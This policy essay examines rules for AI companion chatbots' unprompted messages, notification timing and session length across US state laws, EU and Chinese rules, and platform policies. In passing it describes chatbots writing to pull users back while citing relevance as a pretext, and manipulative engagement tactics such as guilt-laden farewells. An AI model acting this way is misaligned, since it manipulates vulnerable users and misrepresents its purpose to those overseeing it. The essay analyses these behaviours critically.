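Under this clause, the agent sends the news about the earlier interview at 6:07. It doesn't send "Do you want to talk it through?" at 1 a.m. unless the user asked for late check-ins, because the question can wait until they next open the app. A discount that ends at noon can wait until morning. Meta's movie character could write to ask about soundtracks only if the user had asked it to.

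The clause's level of authority would matter as much as its wording. If it had only user-level authority, an operator could cancel it with one explicit instruction, so at least its final sentence would have to rank above operator instructions. But then a patient who asked a pharmacy's agent for fewer messages in March might miss one they badly need in June about a recalled drug. An exception for serious danger would solve this, but operators would then argue about what counts as serious.

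Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new Spec for including many examples that have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. This clause leaves many difficult cases unresolved, such as a user who asked for a message every night and now seems unable to sleep without it. The clause permits the messages because the user requested them. The agent could ask during the day whether the user still wants them, but if the answer is yes, the agent has no further guidance. OpenAI warns against both optimising for immediate approval and privately deciding what someone "really" wants, and the two warnings conflict in this case.

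Or suppose someone writes about suicide in the evening and then stops replying. A message at 1 a.m. might reach them when they most need help, or it might wake them from sleep they badly need. The clause requires the agent to weigh these outcomes, but the agent has very little information about which is more likely.

A user can also get too many messages even when each one passes the test. An agent that finds six useful things in a day may send six alerts, and it may not know how many the user's other apps have sent. A daily limit would help, although the agent would then need to reserve part of it for urgent messages.

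The ban on writing just to bring people back may be the hardest part to enforce, because it depends on the agent's purpose. An agent trained to get replies could break the ban and still give a relevant reason every time. In Wang and colleagues' group-chat test, models justified nearly all their interruptions by relevance alone. A better test would ignore the stated reasons and compare how often the agent writes to otherwise similar users who have and have not stopped opening the app. If it writes more often to those who have stopped, it is probably trying to win them back.

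## What current laws say about notifications, unprompted messages and session length

Several US states have recently passed laws on companion chatbots that cover how the chatbots deliver messages as well as what the messages say. A developer can face fines and lawsuits for breaking a statute, but mostly risks embarrassment for ignoring its own model specification. California's SB 243 and a 2025 New York law are already in force. Laws in Washington and Oregon and a second New York law take effect on January 1, 2027, and most of California's Adam's Law takes effect on July 1, 2027. These laws protect children far more than adults, and none of them regulates how fast a chatbot answers.

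### The defaults in Adam's Law

Adam's Law (SB 1119) is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 "after coaching by ChatGPT", according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly passed it 64 to 4. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

From July 1, 2027, according to the statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that lets people under 18 use a companion chatbot must set four defaults for them:

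- Push notifications are off.
- Persistent memory is off, so the chatbot doesn't use earlier conversations in later ones.
- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total time with all of the operator's companion chatbots is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's. The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. Operators can let them resume stored conversations, and operators with effective safeguards can apparently leave memory on.

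The notification default applies at all hours and to every purpose. It blocks the 1 a.m. message about the interview, but also a 4 p.m. homework reminder that a 17-year-old asked for. However, it covers only push notifications, a term the law doesn't define, and the law doesn't mention email or text messages. Nor does it forbid a chatbot to write first, so a companion could leave a message inside the app for a child to find after school. The memory default limits the content of that message, since a chatbot that can't use earlier conversations can't ask how the interview went.

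The time limits have gaps too. The law doesn't specify how long a break must last before a new session begins, so a child might be able to use both hours with a one-minute pause between them. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day.

Another clause requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from discouraging breaks or "suggesting the child needs to return frequently". "Come back every night or I'll lose track of you" would clearly count, whether it arrived as an alert or in an open chat, but "See you tomorrow!" is harder to classify. This duty is weaker than the defaults, probably because an operator can switch off notifications completely but can't control every sentence a model writes.

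### Who must comply, and what they must check

Under Adam's Law, an operator is a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. This includes a startup whose chatbot uses a model rented from another company, but apparently not a company that only supplies the model. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff.

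Adam's Law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). The definition covers chatbots that give human-like responses, are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service or certain kinds of productivity work. A general assistant that people also use for companionship may still be covered, because being capable of companionship is enough. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that definitions like this one may capture tutors and assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship.

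Operators are supposed to learn a user's age group from a signal that the operating system or app store sends under an earlier California law. An operator can instead give every user the child protections. It then can't change the default settings until it actually knows that the user is an adult, so adults would also start with notifications off. A company that bars children must still determine users' ages and publicly describe how it does so.

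Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children from its "design, configuration, and operation" and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each harm the law covers, such as severe psychological harm, and cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify that choice.

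This could lead operators to study how they deliver messages, since the public benchmarks for emotional dependence leave out notifications. But the law doesn't specifically require them to test when messages arrive. A modification is "substantial" only if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. If a parent has turned notifications on and the operator moves the daily alert from 8 p.m. to 11 p.m., the operator could argue that this changes neither.

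An independent auditor must check whether the operator has followed the law. For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by January 1, 2029. Chatbots released after that date need an audit before release. Audits then follow every two years, or sooner if the operator's assessment shows that a planned modification would increase the risk to children. The operator sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause.

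Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, so the largest companies will face audits years before most companion startups, even though a small app can send just as many messages. The statute also contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by January 1, 2027. If it does, the version that applies leaves out the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 would supply them.

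An audit under either version mostly covers policies and internal controls. The auditor has to describe how the operator tested its protective measures, but doesn't have to find out whether they improved children's sleep.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. An operator that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a child woken by one alert would probably have no case.

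### A six-month gap in California's break reminder

SB 243 has been in force since January 1, 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must show a notice at least every three hours during "continuing" interactions, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Gluck notes that the law leaves unclear how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour period.

Adam's Law deletes this requirement and sets no later date for the deletion. The bill also has no urgency clause, so the deletion would take effect when California bills normally do, on January 1 of the following year. The new defaults don't start until July 1, so California law will apparently require no break reminder for children from January 1 through June 30, 2027.

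The same deletion removes SB 243's duties to tell known minors that they are talking to AI and to take measures against producing sexually explicit images for them. Operators must still tell any user who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person that it is AI. Another bill could replace the deleted duties, and companies can choose to keep showing break reminders. Companies that run one version of their product nationwide have a reason to keep them, because Oregon's break reminder becomes compulsory on the day California's requirement ends.

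From July, California will require "usage reminders" for children but won't specify how often they must appear. The one-hour session limit makes a three-hour reminder unnecessary for most children, but not for those whose parents raise the limit.

### Washington and Oregon

Washington's HB 2225 comes closer to regulating unprompted messages. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 24, 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). If an operator knows a user is a minor, or if the chatbot is directed to minors, the operator must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship". This wording appears in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and in Gluck's comparison of the laws as enacted,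 which also shows an added exemption for narrow educational tools.

An alert reading "I'm here if you feel low tonight" would probably violate this rule at any hour, while one about unfinished homework probably wouldn't. Meta's movie character is a harder case, because a question about soundtracks might invite the user to return for companionship even though it isn't emotional support.

Washington also requires operators to tell all users that the chatbot isn't human, at the start and then at least every three hours, or every hour for minors. Gluck points out that the state doesn't require reminders to take a break. People can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows triple damages. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) adds that the law sets no fixed sum per violation.

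Oregon's SB 1546 was enacted a week after Washington's law and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to remind a user to take a break at least every three hours if they know or have reason to believe the user is a minor. People who suffer an injury from a violation can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

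Oregon also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent companions from giving minors rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time they spend. A companion that praised a child at unpredictable moments to keep them chatting would fit this description. A plaintiff would have to prove that purpose, which would be difficult without the operator's internal records.

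Oregon and Washington both restrict what a chatbot can write when a minor tries to leave. In Oregon, it can't respond with unsolicited messages that simulate loneliness or are meant to arouse guilt or sympathy. The "one more thing" farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested relies on curiosity, so Oregon's rule probably wouldn't cover it. Washington's separate ban on statements designed to discourage breaks might cover it.

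### New York's two laws

New York's 2025 law defines the products it covers partly by whether they ask unprompted questions. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) explains that, under this law, an AI companion simulates a relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and sustaining a conversation about personal matters. Oregon's definition has nearly the same three parts and joins them with "and", so a product must meet all three.

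Read literally, these definitions exclude a chatbot that remembers everything and talks with someone daily, as long as it never brings up the user's feelings first. An operator could avoid the rest of the law, including Oregon's break reminder, by removing unprompted questions about feelings. That might be a good result if those questions are the main problem, but a lonely user could become just as dependent on a chatbot that only answers.

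New York's law on AI chatbots took effect on November 5, 2025. It requires a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Adults get this reminder too. Only the attorney general can enforce the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on October 28, 2026. When the user is a minor, it bans unprompted questions about the user's emotions and unprompted content about them that goes beyond a direct response. It also stops a chatbot from using a minor's health information or personal matters if the chatbot learned them more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session.

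Suppose the nervous person with the interview is 16. If the chatbot writes "You sounded worried about the interview" at 3 p.m., just after the teenager mentions it, the message is a direct response. The same message at 1 a.m. would be unprompted and would draw on a session that ended before dinner, so it seems to break both rules, even though only ten hours have passed. A 1 a.m. alert that reads "Three new films are out" might break neither. New York therefore considers who started the exchange only when the message is emotional or personal, and it sets no quiet hours.

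The law might not cover notifications at all. It applies to features that operate "at any point during" an interaction between the chatbot and a user, and an operator could argue that an alert to a sleeping teenager comes before any interaction. A court might well reject this argument, since notifications are the most obvious target of the ban on unprompted questions.

New York's law applies to almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, with narrow exemptions for uses such as customer service. An operator can offer the features banned for minors only to users it has verified as adults, so an adult who refuses the age check should get the version for minors. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes Gluck's concern that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational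 responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Reports differ on when S9051B takes effect. The bill text, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) all give January 1, 2027, and operators should plan for that date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions an unnamed news report that gave June 1, 2027. It also mentions an approval memo attached to the bill. The date could still move, because New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it later.

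### Rules written for feeds, calls and texts

The clearest limits on when platforms can send notifications come from social media laws. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) bars platforms from sending minors notifications about algorithmic feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's consent. It takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalizes its rules. California's SB 976 (2024) restricts notifications to minors during the same hours and during the school day, but a federal court blocked those limits at the end of 2024 while a free-speech challenge continued.

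Neither law covers a companion app without a feed. Whether they cover a chatbot character on Instagram is less clear. SB 976 covers notifications from a service that has an addictive feed, which could include an alert about a character's message, while New York's act covers only notifications about the feed. In September 2026, Newsom also signed a law against addictive social media features for users under 16, ABC News reports.

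US rules on automated calls and texts protect adults as well. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, companies generally need consent before they call someone's mobile phone with an artificial voice, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. For texts, the consent rule applies only if the company uses an autodialer, which the Supreme Court in 2021 limited to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A companion that texts a number its user supplied usually doesn't use such equipment, so the rule usually doesn't cover its texts.

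Federal rules also bar telephone solicitations before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. But a solicitation has to encourage a purchase or similar transaction, and the rules exempt calls to existing customers and people who gave permission, so a companion chatbot's text about a user's interview would probably be lawful at 1 a.m. These rules don't cover push notifications, which are neither calls nor texts. If the chatbot instead phoned the user and spoke the same message, the operator would need consent.

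### The European Union and China

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for direct marketing by email, text or automated call, with an exception for companies that market similar products to their own customers. An unprompted message such as "How did the interview go?" isn't marketing in any ordinary sense, even if the operator hopes it will lead to a subscription. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media. That could include push notifications, but the message would have to be a solicitation, and one message a night might not count as persistent.

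The AI Act has broader rules on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans protect adults and could apply to the timing of a message. An operator might violate them by training a system to find isolated people and write to them when they were least able to resist. But the bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which would be hard to establish because nobody has published a trial of such messages.

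The Digital Services Act prohibits manipulative interface design on online platforms, meaning services that distribute users' content to the public. A chatbot service that only holds private conversations usually falls outside that definition. For platforms that minors use, the European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines recommend switching push notifications off by default and keeping them off during sleeping hours.

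The Digital Fairness Act is supposed to address addictive design and dark patterns more widely. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states must then agree on a text, so chatbot companies will not have to comply with it soon.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services. The draft would require services to remind adults as well as minors to pause after two hours of continuous use. Services would also have to provide an easy way to leave and couldn't obstruct people who wanted to. The draft has separate protections for minors, including controls that let guardians limit how long minors use a service.

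### The provisions by what they regulate

| What it regulates | Provision | Whom it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Adam's Law: push notifications off by default | Children in California, and adults if the operator gives everyone the child defaults | From July 1, 2027 |
| Channel | Telephone Consumer Protection Act: consent for calls with an AI voice | People in the US | In force |
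| Channel | ePrivacy Directive: consent for marketing by email, text or automated call | People in the EU | In force |
| Hour | SAFE for Kids Act: no feed notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. without parental consent | Minors in New York | 180 days after final rules |
| Hour | SB 976: no notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. or in school hours without parental consent | Minors in California | Blocked by a court in 2024 |
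| Hour | Federal telemarketing rules: no solicitations before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. | People in the US, with exceptions for existing customers | In force |
| Duration | Adam's Law: one hour a session, two hours a day | As for push notifications | From July 1, 2027 |
| Duration | SB 243: break reminder every three hours | Known minors in California | In force, apparently until January 1, 2027 |
| Duration | Oregon's SB 1546: break reminder every three hours | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors | From January 1, 2027 |
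| Duration | China's draft rules: reminder to pause after two hours | Users of any age | Draft of December 2025 |
| Duration, for a notice that the chatbot isn't human | New York's 2025 law: every three hours | All users | In force |
| Duration, for a notice that the chatbot isn't human | Washington's HB 2225: every three hours, or every hour for minors | All users | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who writes first, and words | New York's S9051B: no unprompted questions about emotions | Minors, and users whose age the operator hasn't checked | From January 1, 2027 |
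| Who writes first, and words | Washington's HB 2225: no prompting to return for emotional support or companionship | Minors | From January 1, 2027 |
| Words | Adam's Law: no suggesting that the child needs to return frequently | Children in California | From July 1, 2027 |
| Words | Oregon's SB 1546: no guilt or simulated distress when the user wants to leave | Minors | From January 1, 2027 |
| Words and design | EU AI Act: no manipulation likely to cause significant harm | People of any age | In force |
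| Response latency | None | Nobody | None |

Unprompted questions also appear in the definitions in Oregon's law and New York's 2025 law, where they help determine which products the law covers.

### What adults get, and the missing rule on latency

State companion chatbot laws in the US give adults who have passed an age check little beyond a periodic notice that the chatbot isn't human. None of them stops an operator from sending an adult ten messages a night or requires it to offer quiet hours. Adults have to rely on their phone's settings and on general consumer law. Eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

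At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices that affect people of any age. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, with a focus on children and teenagers. The orders were part of a study and didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Because the FTC can compel answers, such orders are one of the few ways an outsider can see the tests behind an operator's contact policy.

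No provision in the table sets a minimum or maximum response time, or requires an operator to disclose an artificial delay. Adam's Law bans dark patterns, but only in the design of the child-safety features and controls it requires. An operator might violate that ban by making its parental-controls page load slowly to discourage parents, but not by delaying a chatbot's reply for nine seconds to make it seem thoughtful.

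General rules against deception could cover some delays. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An operator that displays "Analyzing your request" after the answer is finished makes a false statement, and the FTC could argue that people pay for the product partly because they believe that message. An unexplained pause with a pulsing cursor is harder to challenge because the operator has stated nothing. Tan and colleagues also found that such a pause had only a small effect on how thoughtful the answers seemed.

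## Who should govern timing and contact

Most laws on chatbot contact put the duty on the operator. But an operator may rent its model from one company and reach its users through another, and both could also stop some unwanted messages. Four tests help compare the parties that could govern timing and contact. Control is the power to change when and how a message arrives. Information is knowledge of which messages went out and how people reacted. Incentive is what the party gains or loses when people get fewer unwanted messages. Accountability is whether anyone can make the party correct its mistakes or pay for them.

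| Candidate | Control | Information | Incentive | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and sets contract terms | Sees requests for text, rarely deliveries | Protects its reputation, but may earn more when apps run the model more | Mostly its own published policies |
| Operator | Sets the schedule, hour, channel and instructions | Holds the full records and can run trials | Often profits when people come back | Regulators, auditors and lawsuits |
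| Platform | Can demote alerts or cut off a sender | Sees alerts and complaints, but not why a message went out | Wants tolerable alerts, but may compete with the operator | Mostly its own rules, limited by competition law |
| User | Can mute, schedule or delete the app | Knows their own sleep and wishes, but not the operator's plans | Has the most at stake, but may be tempted in the moment | Bears the consequences |
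| Regulator | Can bind all competitors, but only through general rules | Knows what companies disclose or what it can compel | Can get credit for acting even if a rule does little | Courts and elections |

### Developers and their contracts

A few developers supply the models behind many apps, so each developer could use one contract term to bind all the operators that rent its model. The term might allow unprompted messages only to people who asked for them, and require operators to give the model the user's local time. A developer could cut off an operator that refused, which is much faster than a lawsuit. It could also train the model not to send a message unless it would be useful, so that each app wouldn't have to solve this problem separately.

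Enforcing such a term would be hard because developers rarely see when an alert reaches a phone. They could demand delivery records, but then a second company would know when lonely people are awake. An operator that disliked the term could switch to a model it can download and run itself. Developers that charge by the amount of text also earn more from an app that runs the model 48 times a day than from one that runs it twice.

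Some policymakers want to hold developers responsible anyway. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science recommends that a chatbot law clearly cover both developers and deployers, its term for companies that make a chatbot available. The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) covers both. Under the version Senator Ed Markey put to the Commerce Committee, a developer or deployer that knows a user is a minor may not configure the chatbot to send notifications, write without being prompted or show typing bubbles. The committee amended the bill and advanced it in August 2026.

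A company that only rents out a model usually doesn't configure the app's notifications or know who the users are. The bill also counts knowledge that circumstances fairly imply, so a developer that supplies an app advertised to schoolchildren might count as knowing that children use it. But it would break the rule only if it had also configured the chatbot to contact them. The developer's duty would therefore mostly affect companies that run their own chatbots.

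### Operators and their income

Operators can adjust contact more precisely than anyone else because they set the schedule, see when each user replies, and can test a change on some users before applying it to everyone. TechNet, a technology trade group, made a similar argument against fixed limits in an earlier version of Adam's Law. According to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill, TechNet objected that time limits and notification windows would replace the operator's own risk assessment. A rule that suits companion chatbots might be wrong for an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

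But an operator that assesses its own notifications has a conflict of interest, because those notifications bring it income. The risk that users will mute it gives it some reason to send fewer messages, but not to users who feel compelled to answer. JCOTS concludes that voluntary commitments by social media companies have been largely ineffective, and cites evidence that companies used internal research to increase engagement in ways that harmed users' wellbeing.

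Companies could reduce this conflict of interest without giving up control. According to the Assembly analysis, 42 state attorneys general urged AI companies in December 2025 to separate revenue decisions from decisions about model safety, and to judge executives partly on safety. Their letter was about flattering and delusional answers, but the idea would also suit notifications. For example, employees whose bonuses don't depend on how many users open the app could set the limit on night-time messages.

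The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told California lawmakers that annual risk assessments and independent audits would burden small companies disproportionately. That objection is fair, but quiet hours are much cheaper because an operator can add them to its scheduler once and apply them to everyone. This is a reason to require simple controls from all operators and expensive trials only from large ones.

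### What messaging services and app stores require

Platforms already limit when businesses can message people first. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* (2026) requires a business to have a person's phone number or username and the person's permission to send messages. The business must start the conversation with a Meta-approved template. Once the person writes, the business can reply freely for 24 hours, and each new message from the person restarts the 24 hours.

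This rule is stricter than most laws on companion chatbots, and it protects adults too, but it has gaps. Meta's *Get opt-in for WhatsApp* (2025) allows general permission that doesn't mention WhatsApp, so a box ticked during sign-up might be enough. The policy also sets no quiet hours. If a user sends a message at 3 p.m. about an interview, the 24-hour window is still open at 1 a.m., and a chatbot could write then to ask how they feel. Every reply restarts the window, which gives operators a reason to seek at least one a day.

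Meta has separate restrictions for AI companies. Since January 15, 2026, it has let them offer general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp's business platform only where the law requires it, according to Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). Those markets are currently the European Economic Area, Brazil and Türkiye. These assistants may also send freely written messages only to answer a user within the 24-hour window. In Brazil, Meta charges the AI company for each of these messages, so three short replies cost three times as much as one long reply. A fee per message discourages needless contact, but it also makes useful answers more expensive.

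Meta also runs its own chatbots, so it has a commercial reason to keep rivals out. Its AI Studio characters could write first to people who had sent five messages within 14 days, while other companies can send freely written messages only within 24 hours of the user's last one. Whatever Meta's reasons for these rules, a company that sets contact limits while competing for users' attention needs outside supervision.

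Messenger's rules are similar. Meta's *Overview for the Messenger Platform* (2026) says that a person must start the conversation and that the business should reply within 24 hours. After that, Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy* allows a business to write in other ways, such as with approved message tags, utility messages and marketing messages. According to Meta's answers to developers' questions, utility messages are for things like appointment updates and can't contain marketing, and marketing messages can go only to subscribers. A "thinking of you" message from an AI companion doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

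Meta first warns businesses that break its WhatsApp rules. According to Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy and spam enforcement* (2025), it then blocks repeat offenders from sending templates for one or three days, or from sending anything for up to 30 days. After that, it can lock the account or remove it permanently. Businesses can appeal many of these decisions, and a review typically takes 24 to 48 hours. Meta can also limit how many messages a business sends when many users block or report it.

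User complaints are a good way to detect spam but a poor way to detect dependence. Suppose an AI companion messages 10,000 people at night, and 100 block it while 2,000 reply. Counting blocks would give a complaint rate of 1% but miss anyone among the 2,000 who felt unable to ignore the message.

Apple's app store rule on notifications is broader and vaguer. An app must work without them, and it can send promotions only to users who have explicitly opted in and can opt out, according to the text quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *New App Store Guidelines for Push Notifications and More*. An operator that abuses notifications may lose the right to send them. Because apps must work without notifications, companion users can refuse alerts and keep the chatbot. The rule on promotions probably doesn't cover "Do you want to talk it through?", because the message advertises nothing. Apple once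 banned advertising in notifications altogether, but some developers ignored the ban and Apple didn't enforce it, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Formally Begins Permitting Ads in Push Notifications*.

Google relies heavily on Android's built-in controls. Since Android 13, an app has needed the user's permission to send most notifications, and the user can silence each category of an app's notifications separately. Google Play also has policies that apply to promotional notifications, according to *Push Notification Regulations*, a guide by the marketing software company Capillary for its clients. Google cannot tell from these controls whether a message is good for the person who gets it. Apple and Google also take a share of many subscriptions sold through their stores, so they too can profit when a companion app keeps its subscribers.

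### Users, parents and defaults

The best argument for leaving contact to users is that they want different things. One person may value a 10 p.m. message that another finds oppressive, and neither a company nor a legislature can easily tell which person is which. Ambrose (2026) uses the same reasoning to support parental control in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. Ambrose argues that what harms one child may be valuable to another, and wants parents to have simple tools for controls such as time limits and rewards. Ambrose also praises a Senate bill for letting parents turn off push notifications.

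Such tools help only people who find and use them. JCOTS points out that parental controls require parents to manage different settings across many products, and that companies often change how those settings work. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported Adam's Law, similarly argued for strict defaults because parents can't realistically keep up with every new control. Adults face the same difficulty with their own apps, and few use the time limits already on their phones.

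A default can protect people who never open the settings and still leave the choice to those who do. The Senate bill that Ambrose praises, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), would set family accounts to the most protective option and let parents loosen it. JCOTS recommends giving all users adjustable settings, with the riskier features off until they choose them. For unprompted messages, this would mean a companion sends none until the user turns them on.

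The way a product asks for permission can also put pressure on the user. If a companion says "I'd love to check on you tonight, is that okay?", refusing may feel unkind. A plain settings screen would put less pressure on the user. It should offer separate choices for requested reminders, urgent warnings and messages that only start a conversation, because a user with only one switch must give up the useful messages to stop the others.

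### What regulators can add

If night-time messages bring users back, a companion app that stops sending them may lose users to a competitor that continues. A law that binds both apps removes this disadvantage. Regulators can also demand records that users, researchers and rival companies have no right to see.

JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It still recommends legislation, because some people have suffered extreme harm and because waiting for conclusive evidence about social media delayed action for years. It also wants Virginia to review, after one year, the data from a new law so that legislators can correct mistakes.

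Ambrose thinks such laws copy the failures of social media regulation, arguing that fixed time limits take decisions away from parents and that children can get round them by opening second accounts. Ambrose also opposes compulsory break reminders, and says chatbot companies should be as free as streaming services to decide whether and how often to show them. The point about second accounts is a good one, but children can get round parental time limits the same way. Leaving reminders to companies works only if they offer effective ones even when these reduce use, and TikTok's reported handling of its own prompt makes that doubtful.

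Regulators may act too slowly, or they may rush and write the wrong rules. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, and California will apparently end one break reminder six months before its replacement begins. Enforcement may also be weak. JCOTS says that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, and that state attorneys general are often short of resources.

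In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, asked legislators for objective, testable requirements about concrete product features. It objected to phrases such as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment" because courts would have to judge tone and intent. It also proposed a defence for companies that took reasonable steps, such as disclosing that the chatbot is AI and having a protocol for users who mention suicide.

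The foundation didn't discuss notifications, but many rules about them would meet its standard. Anyone with a test phone can check whether an alert arrived at 1 a.m., whereas reasonable people can disagree about whether praise was excessive. JCOTS also prefers regulating design features to regulating content, but its list of design features includes limited flattery and a default model that doesn't imitate empathy, both of which depend on what the chatbot says. The two organisations' positions are closer on notifications than on design in general.

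A testable rule can still work poorly. For example, an app banned from sending alerts between midnight and 6 a.m. could send ten between 10 p.m. and midnight. The June 2026 version of Adam's Law included an overnight ban like this and another during school hours, and TechNet opposed both as too prescriptive. The final law's all-day default is simpler to check, but it blocks more of the messages that children want. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, had asked legislators to protect all users, but the final defaults apply to children.

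### When a contact rule restricts speech

In the United States, a rule about contact may also have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so WhatsApp can refuse to deliver messages that a state might not be allowed to ban.

Courts normally apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that depend on what a message says. Such a law must serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little speech as possible. A law that limits the time or manner of speech regardless of its content usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. A ban on all alerts after midnight is more likely to get the easier test than Washington's rule against prompting minors to return "for emotional support or companionship". A legislature that targets only the worrying messages therefore takes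 a greater legal risk than one that also blocks homework reminders.

Courts can block even a rule about hours. In December 2024, a federal district court blocked the part of California's SB 976 that restricted social media notifications to minors. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice LLC v. Bonta* explains that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had argued that the law limited its members' ability to speak to minors and minors' access to speech. In January 2025, an appeals court put the whole law on hold during the appeal, the Daily Journal reported.

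On September 9, 2025, the appeals court rejected most of NetChoice's challenge to the provisions that the lower court had left standing, and told the lower court to modify its order (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2025). The judges upheld a rule that makes minors' accounts private by default because it passed intermediate scrutiny, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). They also refused to block the limits on personalised feeds, mainly because NetChoice had not shown how those limits burdened companies' expression, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* explains. The block on the notification limits appears to remain in force, because this appeal concerned the parts NetChoice had lost.

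In March 2026 the same appeals court overturned large parts of an order blocking California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). This may encourage states to describe notification limits as design rules. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) already does so in its KIDS Act, which lists push alerts as a "design feature" alongside infinite scrolling. The label won't settle the matter, because a notification is both an app feature and a message to a person.

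Adam's Law sets a default, like the private-account rule that survived. But like SB 976's notification limits, which the court blocked, it stops a company's messages until a parent agrees, and it does so all day. If someone challenges the law, California will probably argue that messages from an AI deserve less protection than messages from a person.

The Assembly analysis sets out the basis for this argument. In a 2024 Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that an algorithm's choices might get less protection when they are further removed from a human's decision. Her remarks were about social media moderation, however, and did not bind the other justices. In 2025, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and let the case continue as a product liability claim. The parties later settled.

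Oddly, this reasoning might give strong protection to a reminder that an employee wrote and scheduled for 1 a.m., as the company's own speech, but less to a more personal message because a model chose its words and timing. Users could also object to limits on messages, since the First Amendment protects the right to receive speech. A law that allows messages to anyone who has asked for them avoids most of that objection, which is another reason to base rules for adults on consent.

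### A companion app built on a rented model

Suppose a startup's companion app uses another company's model. The app's scheduling software detects that some users answer at 1 a.m. It prompts the model for a friendly line about a user's interview and sends it as a push notification.

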